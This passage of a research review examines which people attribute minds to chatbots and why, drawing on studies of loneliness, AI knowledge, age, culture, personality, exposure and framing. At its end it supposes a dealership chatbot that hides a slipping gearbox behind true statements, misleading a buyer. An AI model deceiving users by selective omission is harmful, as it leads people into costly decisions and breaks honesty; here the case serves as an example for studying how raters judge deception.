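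The table gives the coefficients for these six and some of the others. A coefficient is the change in predicted anthropomorphism, on a seven-point scale, for each one-point increase in the predictor. A dash means the variable was not among the model's significant predictors.

| Measure on day 1 | 20-predictor model | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for company | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Positive personal attitude to AI | 0.23 | 0.25 |
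| Belief that AI has agency | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | – | 0.08 |
| Belief that AI has experience | −0.36 | – |
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | – | 0.15 |
| Negative view of AI's effect on society | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Social health | 1.10 | – |
| Self-esteem | −0.38 | – |
| Extraversion | −0.22 | – |

The larger model has some odd results. People who already believed that AI has feelings supposedly anthropomorphised Replika less, and so did people with worse social health, even though the model also links anthropomorphism to mental health problems and low self-esteem. Odd coefficients like these are common when predictors overlap and the sample is small.

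Guingrich and Graziano emphasise that the wish for company was the only predictor unrelated to AI that both models kept, but its coefficient in the LASSO model was close to zero. Moving from the bottom to the top of the five-point wish scale raises predicted anthropomorphism by 4 × 0.42 = 1.7 points in the larger model and by 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 points in the LASSO model. LASSO shrinks coefficients by design, so the real difference may well be somewhere in between.

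The other five predictors in the LASSO model are all opinions about AI. People who liked AI and credited it with agency or consciousness on day 1 later saw more of a mind in Replika. This result is useful but partly circular, because it predicts what people think of one chatbot from what they already thought of AI.

### Loneliness, wanting company and fear of rejection

Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or worse relationships than one wants. A widower may be lonely for years and have long since stopped looking for anyone new. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that chronically lonely people can come to distrust others and be less keen to engage with them, which would weaken their motive to find a companion in a chatbot. A wish for company can be much briefer. A student with plenty of friends may feel it for one evening when they are all away. Attachment anxiety is a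 lasting trait, and a happily married woman who keeps worrying that her husband will leave may have it.

According to the three-factor theory, people anthropomorphise because they want contact, so the wish for company and attachment anxiety should predict anthropomorphism better than loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that experiments that seemed to make people lonely may instead have made them want company. This would reconcile many of the results, but they proposed it after their own prediction about loneliness had failed.

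Their three questions probably also measured something more lasting than a passing wish. Answers on day 1 predicted anthropomorphism about as well on day 21 (0.38) as on day 7 (0.34), and one evening's mood should have worn off by then. The more lasting trait could be attachment anxiety, but Guingrich and Graziano didn't measure it, and Bartz and colleagues measured it only in people judging gadgets.

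A general need to belong is a less likely explanation. In *Connect With Me*, Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021) measured this need in 58 people with questions such as whether they try hard not to do things that make others reject them, then had them chat with Replika for two weeks. Their need to belong was almost unrelated to how humanlike they later found the chatbot (0.05). But the sample was even smaller than Guingrich and Graziano's, and the study used the Replika of 2020, a much less fluent chatbot than today's.

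A standard loneliness questionnaire is a poor choice for identifying which judges are likely to see a mind in a chatbot. Three questions about wanting company take less time and did better in the one study that compared the two on a chatbot. A short measure of attachment anxiety would be worth adding.

### Whether seeing a mind comes first

Seeing a mind in a chatbot could also lead people to turn to it for company. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,379 students in China for *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*. Those who saw more of a mind in chatbots used them for companionship more often (a correlation of 0.39). Loneliness correlated less strongly with companionship use (0.19) and with mind attribution (0.10). After Lai and colleagues accounted for depression, the link between loneliness and mind attribution became slightly negative.

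Loneliness predicted companion use most strongly among students who attributed little mind to chatbots. This suggests that lonely students may use a chatbot for company without first believing it has a mind.

These students answered all the questions at one time, so their answers can't show what came first. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 473 students, has the same problem. Its statistical model reverses the usual order, so that seeing AI as humanlike leads people to like it, then to feel supported by it, and finally to feel a stronger need to belong. The data fit this sequence, but correlations like these could also fit the opposite one, and Tian and colleagues don't claim to have shown which is right. Christoforakos and colleagues' participants found Replika more humanlike if they had confided in it more (0.38), but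 here too either could have led to the other.

The 21-day experiment provides better evidence because its participants didn't choose Replika and reported their wish for company before chatting with it, so their view of Replika can't have caused that wish. But it also suggests that chatting with Replika increases the wish for company. On day 7, Replika users rated their wish for company at 1.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.46 for word-game players. The gap was similar on day 14 and no longer significant on day 21. People who want company may therefore see more of a mind in a chatbot, and chatting with it may temporarily make them want company more.

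Outside an experiment, people choose whether to download a companion app. If lonely people and people who see minds in chatbots are both more likely to download one, its users will on average be lonelier and more inclined to see a mind in it than non-users, even if neither trait causes the other.

### Whether the attribution does people good

People who see a mind in a chatbot because they want company may benefit from doing so. Peters argues that people can more easily feel understood or liked by a chatbot if they believe it can understand and like people. Peters also uses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of "epistemic innocence" to argue that such a belief can sometimes be excusable even if it is irrational. A belief is epistemically innocent if it helps the person who holds it to know or understand things in a way that any less irrational belief available to them would not.

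A bereaved woman who can't leave her home might talk to a chatbot every night about her life. On Peters's account, believing that it understands her encourages her to keep telling her story, which helps her remember her past and hold on to a sense of who she is. Giving up the belief might distress her more than she could bear. A man who could see his friends but finds a chatbot more convenient doesn't have the same excuse for believing that it understands him, because he could easily accept that it is a machine and would lose only some entertainment.

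The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the woman needs the belief. People also confide in diaries, which they know can't understand them, and Peters concedes that some users may get the benefits of a chatbot without thinking it is conscious.

The 21-day study gives only limited support to the claim that attribution helps. By day 21, people who anthropomorphised Replika more were much more likely to say that it had been good for their social lives (a correlation of 0.71). Guingrich and Graziano calculated that anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting that Replika had affected one's social life, for better or worse. But participants rated Replika's mind and its effects in the same surveys, and someone who simply enjoyed using it might have rated both generously. Scores on a separate social health questionnaire, which didn't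 ask about Replika, were unrelated to anthropomorphism. The Replika group as a whole also ended up no less lonely than the people who had played word games.

Guingrich and Graziano classed 31 of the Replika users as psychologically vulnerable, based on measures such as mental health, loneliness and self-esteem. These are the people Peters's argument is meant to protect, but they didn't report greater effects on their social lives than the other 47 users either.

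There may also be harms. Bartz and colleagues worry that finding company in objects lets disconnected people put off the riskier step of forming new relationships, and Peters accepts that the harm done by outright delusions may vastly outweigh any benefit. Guingrich and Graziano found little sign that people became dependent on the app. Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. However, the Replika users had been paid to try the app, and people who seek out a companion app for company may find it harder to stop.

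## Knowledge, use, age, culture and personality

Besides how much they want company, people who talk to the same chatbot differ in how much they know about language models, how often they use them, and how people in the country where they grew up think about machines. Researchers have linked several of these differences to mind attribution, but most of the links are small, and some are positive in some studies and negative in others.

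### Knowledge about AI

Three-factor theory predicts that people who understand how a chatbot produces its words will see less of a mind in it, because they can explain those words without relying on what they know about humans. Mara, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Disposition* by showing laypeople and AI experts excerpts from conversations with LaMDA, the model that Blake Lemoine had declared conscious. According to Human-IST's *Paper accepted at the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2026), a summary from a co-author's institute, readers in both groups who knew more about AI anthropomorphised LaMDA less.

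According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an AI vendor's summary of the same paper, the 307 laypeople averaged 3.14 for anthropomorphism and the 130 experts 2.72. Their average scores for AI knowledge were further apart, at 1.74 and 2.90. Comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the experts also enjoyed difficult thinking more and probably differed in other ways. The correlation within each group is better evidence, but it doesn't establish cause, since people who already regard chatbots as mere programs may be more inclined to read about how they work.

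Dreksler and colleagues found a small gap between AI researchers and the public when they asked about experience alone. On average, AI researchers put the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience 3.8 percentage points lower than the public did, which is only about a sixth of a standard deviation because answers within each group varied so much. But AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was also lower, at 10% compared with 25% for the public.

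The two groups disagreed more about what a machine needs subjective experience for. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. The researchers had no such majority for any task on the list. This difference may partly explain how knowledge reduces attribution. Someone who believes that comforting people requires feelings, and then finds a chatbot comforting, has a reason to conclude that it feels something. He wouldn't have that reason if he knew that a program can learn to write comforting sentences from examples. But knowledge doesn't always prevent attribution, since Lemoine was a Google engineer.

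People who know less about AI are also more willing to use it, according to Longoni, Appel and Tully (2025) in *Knowing Less About AI Makes People More Open to Having It*. This finding concerns willingness to use AI, but Mara and colleagues' results suggest a connection with attributing minds to it. Among laypeople, those who knew less anthropomorphised LaMDA more, and those who anthropomorphised it more also wanted to use it more. This pattern did not hold for experts, who anthropomorphised LaMDA less than laypeople but were keener to use it (4.10 against 3.26). Experts who did anthropomorphise it tended to feel uncomfortable.

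### Frequency of use

In Colombatto and Fleming's 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious. In an undergraduate thesis, *Factors Involved On The Attribution Of Consciousness To Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Sakakibara Olgini Capello (2025) found the reverse among 220 students. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between heavy and light users of AI among 1,100 people who had just chatted with GPT-4o.

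These results could all be right for the time and place of each study. Frequent users in the summer of 2023 were early adopters, and many were probably fascinated by ChatGPT. Frequent users at an American university two years later may mostly have wanted help with essays.

Where frequent users do attribute more mind to chatbots, using them may be the cause, because each fluent conversation is another experience of something that seems to think. Or people who already see a mind in chatbots may use them more. Mara and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. Laypeople who saw more of a mind in LaMDA also wanted to use it more, and they had only read excerpts, so their own conversations with it can't explain the link. Enthusiasm for AI may also lead people both to use chatbots more and to see minds in them.

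A negative link between use and mind attribution could also have more than one explanation. Regular users see more of a chatbot's mistakes and stock phrases, which may make it seem more mechanical. They may also have learned more about how it works, in which case their knowledge, rather than use itself, would explain the link.

The national trend can't show whether using chatbots makes people more likely to say that some AI is sentient. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose by 16 percentage points in two years, while the share who say that some AI is sentient stayed at about one in six. But if becoming a user made a person 10 percentage points more likely to say so, the rise in use would add only 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points to the national figure, which is less than the survey's margin of error.

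### Age

Young adults seem to attribute less of a mind to chatbots than middle-aged people do. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,530 American adults responses from a simulated language model. Those aged 18 to 26 rated it less competent, humanlike and conscious than older generations did. They also trusted it less and thought its answers less accurate. Since competence is closer to intelligence and consciousness is closer to experience, young adults seem more sceptical about both parts of an attributed mind.

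Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that ratings of how humanlike GPT-4o seemed rose with raters' age and then fell. In their regression, age contributes 0.058 × age − 0.0006 × age² points to the rating, which is on a five-point scale. The predicted rating peaks at age 0.058 ÷ (2 × 0.0006) ≈ 48 and is about half a point lower at 20 and about 0.3 points lower at 70. The published coefficients are rounded, so the peak could be a few years earlier or later.

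A curve like this could explain why other researchers find different trends. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, older Poles were slightly more sceptical that ChatGPT is conscious than younger ones. A straight line fitted to the curve would also slope downward if many people in the sample were past the peak. More educated people were slightly more sceptical too, while right-leaning people attributed slightly more consciousness to ChatGPT. The researchers weren't testing predictions about any of these associations.

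These surveys also don't show whether people's views of chatbots change as they get older. The Americans who were under 27 in Cohn and colleagues' study may become less sceptical of chatbots by 48, or their generation may remain sceptical.

There is less evidence on children. In a survey of 487 adolescents aged 13 to 19, neither the tendency to anthropomorphise nor perceptions of AI differed by age. That doesn't show how younger children see chatbots, and they might understand words such as "conscious" differently or not at all.

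### Country and culture

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied 200 people from the United States and 100 from each of nine other countries. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, knowing it was a chatbot, and rated it from 1 ("completely machine-like") to 5 ("completely humanlike"). The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

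That gap is a little over half a standard deviation, larger than most of the differences in this section. But country group accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ratings, so ratings varied far more within each group than between the two. The researchers also grouped the countries after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gap. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with chatbots, because people in some countries tend to give higher ratings whatever the question.

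Seeing a chatbot as humanlike also differs from attributing a mind to it. Across all ten countries, 75% of participants rated GPT-4o as conscious, far more than the share of Americans who call any AI sentient. Yet when asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness. More mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how quickly it replied (23%). Some may have taken "conscious" to mean little more than alert.

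Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine found a different pattern in a study of 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese participants anthropomorphised technology in general the most, followed by Japanese participants and then Americans. Chinese and Japanese participants also expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than Americans did, and their greater anthropomorphism statistically explained part of this difference. Nobody talked to a chatbot in the study, so it measured expected rather than actual enjoyment.

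Folk and colleagues' recruitment could also have widened the gap. Their American participants came from Prolific, and Pauketat and colleagues found Prolific users less likely than a representative sample of Americans to call any AI sentient. Folk and colleagues also excluded people who couldn't say afterwards whether a conversation they had read involved a chatbot or a human. This removed about a third of the Chinese participants and 29% of the Japanese, but only 10% of the Americans, so the three groups may also have differed in how carefully they answered.

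The two studies conflict most clearly on Japan. Japanese people scored higher than Americans on Folk and colleagues' questions about technology, but were in the same low group as Americans after talking to GPT-4o. People may be open to the idea that machines have minds and still find a particular chatbot mechanical. Social media posts add a little evidence about China. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, compared posts from the United States and China and found that Americans saw conversational agents in more functional terms than Chinese users did.

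### Religious and animist belief

A common explanation for such differences is animism, the belief that natural things or objects have a spirit. Shinto and Buddhism don't separate humans from the rest of nature as sharply as Western religions do, so people who grew up around them may find it easier to see a mind in a machine, even if they aren't religious themselves.

Folk and colleagues' results support this only in part. In their three-country study, Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher than Americans on animism. But among Canadian students, the 419 of East Asian descent anthropomorphised more than the 256 of European descent without scoring higher on animism. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' country averages fit the explanation even less well. Their high group includes largely Christian Brazil and Mexico and largely Muslim Egypt and Indonesia, while Japan, the home of Shinto,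 is in the low group.

Comparing countries is also a poor way to study belief, because countries differ in income, language and much else. A better test would be to ask people in one country about their beliefs and then have them all talk to the same chatbot.

### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions). The evidence that any of them predicts mind attribution is weak.

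The largest effects come from Yan and colleagues' simulated conversations. On average, describing the user as extraverted raised the share of messages that attributed a mind to the assistant by 12.1 percentage points. Openness raised it by 8.5 points and neuroticism by 5.2, while agreeableness and conscientiousness made no significant difference. The effect of extraversion shrank by about half without questions such as "What do you think?"

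These figures show how language models portray extraverts, and those portrayals may reflect stereotypes as much as real people. The simulated users also became more inclined to attribute a mind when the description gave them either very little or a great deal of experience with AI. Low AI knowledge also had a small effect, which reversed when the researchers excluded messages that echoed the description.

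Among the real people in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika study, extraversion had the opposite association, though only in the less reliable 20-predictor model. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites research in which openness and neuroticism changed how people responded to chatbots. PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* describes a small study of Chinese users, but an emotional bond doesn't imply that the user attributes a mind to the chatbot, since a nervous person may depend on its reassurance while being sure that it feels nothing.

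Mara and colleagues found that need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard), need for structure and loneliness did not predict how much people anthropomorphized LaMDA. The result for need for structure does not fit well with three-factor theory, which predicts that people who dislike uncertainty will see more minds.

### The general tendency to anthropomorphise

People who see minds in other things are more likely to see one in a chatbot. Sakakibara Olgini Capello found a strong positive relationship between students' general tendency to anthropomorphise and how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. Part of this relationship may come from the questions themselves. The IDAQ, for instance, asks about computers and robots as well as oceans, so a high score includes some opinions about machines. A score based only on animals and natural things would be a fairer test.

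The tendency may also affect what people think a chatbot intends. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes an experiment with four versions of a conversational agent, designed to differ in how artificial and how Machiavellian (calculating and manipulative for selfish ends) they seemed. People saw differences in how artificial the versions were, but not in how Machiavellian.

Participants' tendency to anthropomorphise predicted how Machiavellian the agent seemed, accounting for about 15% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. It had no significant effect on how artificial the agent seemed, and participants' liking for technology affected neither rating. The 15% is a rough estimate, because the study had about 135 participants and most of them anthropomorphised very little. If the result replicates, a rater's judgement that a chatbot is manipulative may partly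 reflect the rater's tendency to anthropomorphise.

### Autistic and schizotypal traits

People in the general population vary in autistic traits, such as finding social cues hard to read, and in schizotypal traits, such as unusual perceptions, odd beliefs and suspicion of others. Having some of these traits is not the same as having a diagnosis.

In a 2011 study of how people judge a range of characters, Kurt Gray, Daniel Wegner and colleagues found that people with more autistic traits saw less agency in adult humans, while people with more schizotypal traits saw more agency and more experience in things that most people consider mindless. Chatbots like today's didn't exist then, so neither result shows how these people would judge one.

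The finding about autistic traits is especially easy to overgeneralize. Seeing less agency in other adults doesn't imply seeing less in a machine, and a chatbot that states everything in words may be easier to read than a face. Sakakibara Olgini Capello also measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, which some autistic people find difficult. Students' scores had no significant association with how conscious they thought ChatGPT was.

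*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* proposes that people with psychotic disorders could be more likely to see intentions and feelings in a chatbot. Some people with these disorders read too much meaning and purpose into what others do, and a chatbot's replies may confirm their interpretation. Others infer too little. This hypothesis doesn't imply that attributing a mind to a chatbot is a symptom of psychosis. About one American in six says that some existing AI is sentient, several times the share who ever have a psychotic disorder.

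### The predictors compared

The table includes loneliness and the wish for company for comparison. A dash means that there is no usable estimate for chatbots.

| Predictor | Who attributes more | Size | Replicated for chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI knowledge | People who know less | 0.42-point gap between laypeople and experts | Partly; AI researchers also gave slightly lower probabilities than the public |
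| Frequency of use | Unclear | – | No; studies found positive, negative and no links |
| Age | Probably middle-aged people | About 0.5 points out of 5 between ages 20 and 48 | Partly; young Americans also gave low ratings |
| Country | People in six of ten countries, including India and Brazil | 0.69 points out of 5 | No; results for Japan conflict |
| Animist belief | Unclear | – | No |
| Big Five traits | Unclear | – | No; extraversion changes direction |
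| General tendency to anthropomorphise | People with a stronger tendency | Strong in one student sample | Not directly |
| Autistic traits | Unknown | – | No |
| Schizotypal traits | Unknown; more mind seen in objects | – | No |
| Wish for company | People who want it more | Correlation of 0.40 | No; one study of 78 people |
| Loneliness | Little or no difference | Correlations of 0.03 and 0.10 | Yes; three studies found little or no link |

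## How exposure, framing and the chatbot's own words change attribution

People with different traits may judge the same chatbot differently, but one person's judgement can also change within minutes. It may depend on what they have just seen the chatbot write, how someone described it to them, and how warm or surprising its replies are. Evaluators control many of these things, sometimes without noticing.

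### Seeing what a chatbot can do

People see more of a mind in a chatbot after reading only a few examples of its writing. *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2023) reported this about four months after ChatGPT appeared. Their later paper, *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (2026), covers four experiments with chatbots including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. One of the researchers describes the experiments in a column, QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Some participants read short examples of replies, and others chatted with the system. Afterwards, participants credited the chatbots with more agency, meaning the capacity to think, plan and act, and in some cases with more experience.

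Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting did. The column suggests that many people who chatted asked factual questions, as if they were using a search engine, while the chosen examples could also show humour and creativity. If so, an evaluator who shows judges a few impressive replies before the test may raise the attributions she wants to measure.

Some of the increase may come from how people use rating scales. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), participants rated their own minds before and after reading a language model's responses. Their ratings rose for both agency (here the ability to do things) and experience. If reading the responses leads people to rate any mind higher, a chatbot's ratings would rise too. But participants also came to see these capacities as less uniquely human,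 which suggests that they were not just giving everything a higher score.

Exposure may have a larger effect on people who are prone to anthropomorphise, but this is less certain. According to the full title of the 2023 preprint, this tendency moderates the increase, presumably by making it larger. The column about the later experiments instead says that people with a stronger tendency attribute more mind to chatbots overall. Suppose exposure raises their ratings from 40 to 50 and everyone else's from 20 to 30. Their ratings are higher throughout, but exposure adds 10 points in both groups, so the tendency does not moderate the effect. It would if their ratings rose from 40 to 60.

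Earlier experience with chatbots may also matter. The column reports that people with more of it attributed more mind to chatbots, and Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that it changed how strongly loneliness predicted ratings of experience. Kang and colleagues found that South Koreans who used chatbots more, or knew more about language models, thought AI consciousness more likely (correlations of 0.31 and 0.34). Mara and colleagues found the opposite for knowledge. Kang and colleagues asked this question after participants had read all 99 passages by Claude 3 Opus, and only 11 of the 123 chose "completely unlikely". Reading so many passages may have made participants less dismissive, but the researchers did not ask them beforehand.

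### Five evenings of friendly conversation

Longer contact doesn't clearly have a larger effect than a few examples. Guingrich and Graziano can't show whether three weeks with Replika changed how much of a mind people attributed to it, because they first asked about this on day 7.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five days of chatting with five days of keeping a journal. The 52 participants, recruited from a university in Singapore, did both in random order, with two days off in between. For the chats, they gave ChatGPT a standard prompt that made it friendly, then talked to it as a friend for about five minutes each evening. They rated AI at the end of each period.

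| Rating | After chatting | After journaling | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 67.8 | 51.6 | Yes |
| Animacy, e.g. "dead" or "alive" (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Anthropomorphism, e.g. "fake" or "natural" (1–5) | 3.20 | 2.98 | No (p = .078) |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.70 | 3.70 | No |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.25 | No |

Ho and colleagues conclude that people may regard chatbots as a separate kind of living thing rather than as humanlike. These results don't support such a sharp distinction. The difference was 0.28 points for animacy and 0.22 for anthropomorphism, so close that chance could easily explain why only one reached significance. In their Bayesian analysis, the anthropomorphism ratings were only about 1.5 times as likely if chatting had no effect as if it had one, which is very weak evidence for no effect. For perceived intelligence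 the ratio was nearly 7, so that null result is more convincing.

The large difference in perceived empathy is also hard to interpret. One of the statements was "The system understood my intentions", and people who had spent the week writing in Word had no recent conversation to judge. Participants gave no ratings before the study, so a difference between the two weeks doesn't show how much either week changed their views. And 27 of the 52 chatted first, so if their impression of ChatGPT lasted into the journaling week, the study would understate the effect of chatting.

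### Machine, tool or companion

People can also come to see more of a mind in chatbots without talking to one. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialised knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how language models produce text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as potential companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and account of how the models learn from data.

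Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models had each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, and everyone else 2.40. Their ratings were 0.53 points higher for both emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47), but hardly differed for physical ones such as feeling tired. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. It also appeared nine months later, when 604 new participants rated ten of the capacities.

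The video about machines did not make people see less of a mind in language models than they did without a video. This is some evidence against the idea that people stop seeing minds in chatbots once they learn how the programs work. Ratings of emotional capacities were already too near the bottom of the scale to fall much, but ratings of cognitive capacities could have fallen substantially. A few minutes of explanation may be too little, or people may think that a machine can reason regardless of how it produces its words.

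No participant watched more than one video, so the experiment doesn't directly show anyone changing their mind. Random assignment makes it very likely, though, that the companion viewers would have given lower ratings on average after a different video. Ratings also varied among people who watched the same video. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points among the companion viewers, more than twice the video's 0.36-point effect.

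Subtler framing may not change attribution. In the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) varied whether a news story used anthropomorphic or computational metaphors, and found no effect on the mental capacities that 529 people ascribed to language models. A video devoted to AI companionship is a much stronger message than a few metaphors. Evaluators probably needn't worry much about whether their instructions say that a model "thinks" or "computes", but introducing it as a companion could raise attribution.

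### Behaviour that people cannot predict

Three-factor theory also predicts that people attribute more of a mind to things that puzzle them. According to *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, one reason is that unpredictable behaviour makes something seem autonomous. Humans are autonomous too, so people then ascribe other human characteristics to it, such as goals.

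*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes an experiment in which people read about gadgets and anthropomorphised the unpredictable ones more than the predictable ones. The review also cites evidence that anthropomorphising something makes it seem more predictable, so a survey that found no link between anthropomorphism and predictability could be missing two effects that cancel out. Dreksler and colleagues list several studies in which people attributed more of a mind to a robot when they needed to anticipate or explain its behaviour. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, how much the prediction matters to the person should also affect attribution. Someone relying on a chatbot for medical advice has more reason to work out what it will do than someone asking it for a limerick.

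Gadgets mostly surprise people by malfunctioning, but chatbots can also surprise them by being inventive. If a chatbot makes up a court case, a user may conclude that the program is faulty, while an original joke is more likely to make her feel that it has a mind. Researchers who vary a chatbot's predictability should therefore separate errors from originality, because the two could have opposite effects on mind attribution.

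### Warmth, competence and empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's manner directly by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of two qualities at a time. The qualities were warmth and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for another 57. Each person had 18 interactions, two with each of the nine combinations, on one of four topics ranging from biology to relationship advice.

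Participants rated the chatbot as more humanlike when it was warmer. On a seven-point scale, the rating was 1.02 points higher at medium warmth than at minimal warmth and 1.31 points higher at maximal warmth, so about four fifths of the increase came between minimal and medium. Affective empathy added 0.49 points over its whole range and cognitive empathy added 0.37. Competence did not significantly change the rating, although it raised trust by 2.3 points.

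Because every participant met every version, this is good evidence that the same person's judgement changes with the chatbot's manner. According to the abstract, personal topics amplified the effects, but topic explained little of the variation, and no difference between two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ratings concern human likeness, and a participant might find the warm version more humanlike while thinking that neither version felt anything.

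Kadambi and colleagues used a statistical model in which some participants could give higher ratings than others, but they assumed that warmth changed everyone's rating by the same amount. The 1.31-point increase is therefore an average. Some people may have responded much more strongly, and others may have found a very warm chatbot fake.

### Which features of a reply suggest consciousness

Kang and colleagues' survey let each reader respond differently. Three researchers scored the 99 passages from 1 to 5 on eight features:

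- self-reflection, in which the AI treats itself as a distinct entity and examines its own states
- emotionality, in which it expresses feelings of its own
- empathy with someone else's feelings
- knowledge
- logical reasoning
- fluency, including metaphors, humour and casual speech
- unexpected connections between ideas
- opinions of its own

The readers also rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, from 1 to 5. Kang and colleagues then fitted a separate regression for each reader, which gave each feature a weight for that reader.

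The eight features significantly predicted the ratings of 82 of the 123 readers. Self-reflection significantly raised the ratings of 39 readers and emotionality those of 35, while knowledge lowered the ratings of 39. These are the strongest general tendencies in the data, but each was detectable in fewer than half of the 82 readers. The true numbers may be higher, since 99 ratings per person are too few to detect weak effects.

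Empathy had little effect on consciousness ratings. A chatbot that writes "that must have been frightening" shows only that it recognises fear, whereas "I was frightened for you" implies that it can feel fear. Kadambi and colleagues found that empathy affected how humanlike a chatbot seemed, which is a different measure. For affective empathy, they instructed the chatbot to share the user's feelings.

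The passages came from existing conversations, so the features could overlap with one another or with the topic of the passage. A passage in which Claude wonders whether it has feelings will probably score high on both self-reflection and emotionality. Kang and colleagues checked for overlap, but a feature could pass their check even if the other seven predicted almost 90% of its variation. A stronger test would compare replies that differ in only one feature.

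### The same feature can raise one rating and lower another

Even that test could mislead if researchers reported only an average, because opposite reactions could cancel out. Suppose 100 judges rate how conscious a chatbot seems, from 0 to 100, after reading a plain reply and again after reading a more fluent version with a metaphor and a joke. Half think the fluent version sounds more like a person talking, and the other half think it sounds rehearsed.

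| Judges | Plain reply | Fluent reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who think it sounds like a person | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| 50 who think it sounds rehearsed | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| All 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Suppose 100 judges each rate two replies that differ in fluency. If 50 judges rate the more fluent reply 10 points higher and the other 50 rate it 10 points lower, the average effect of fluency is 0, even though fluency changed every judge's rating. If 70 judges rated it 10 points higher and 30 rated it 10 points lower, the average effect would be +4.

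Fluency is the clearest case of such a split in Kang and colleagues' data. They grouped the 82 readers into seven clusters by how much weight each reader gave each feature. Fluency lowered ratings in one cluster and raised them in another, where knowledge lowered them. A third cluster responded mainly to knowledge, which also lowered its ratings. The other four each gave most weight to a different feature: unexpectedness, self-reflection, opinions or emotionality.

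The evidence that readers respond in opposite ways is stronger than the evidence that they form seven groups. In a pilot with 29 participants and nine features, Kang, Kim and colleagues (*Perceived AI Consciousness*, 2024) found five clusters instead of seven. Kang and Kim later left out one of the 82 readers at a time and could still assign 79 of them to their original cluster, but this doesn't show that a new sample would divide the same way.

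Chance could also create some apparent disagreement. Even if fluency affected nobody, some readers' estimated weights would be positive and others negative. Kang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving unreliable estimates little influence on the clusters. A further check would be to estimate each reader's weights from half of the passages and see whether they predict her ratings of the other half, since a real dislike of fluent replies should appear in both.

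Language models do not reproduce this variety when they act as raters. Kang and Kim had nine models rate the same passages 30 times each, and 268 of the 270 runs fell into the human cluster that gave most weight to self-reflection. Random patterns of weights fell into that cluster only 13% of the time. Other instructions or another human sample might give a different result, but replacing human raters with these nine models on this task would have missed nearly all of the disagreement among the humans.

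## Asking people whether a chatbot means to deceive

Raters need to be given a definition of deception before they can label a chatbot's reply as deceptive. Many definitions refer to what the deceiver believes or intends, so raters who apply one to a chatbot have to judge its mind as well as its words.

### One omission, several verdicts

Suppose a used-car dealer runs a chatbot and tells it to sell as many cars as it can. A buyer asks whether there is anything she should know about a car. The bot's records show that the gearbox slips. The bot replies, truthfully, that the tyres are new and the service history is complete, and the buyer concludes that the car is sound.

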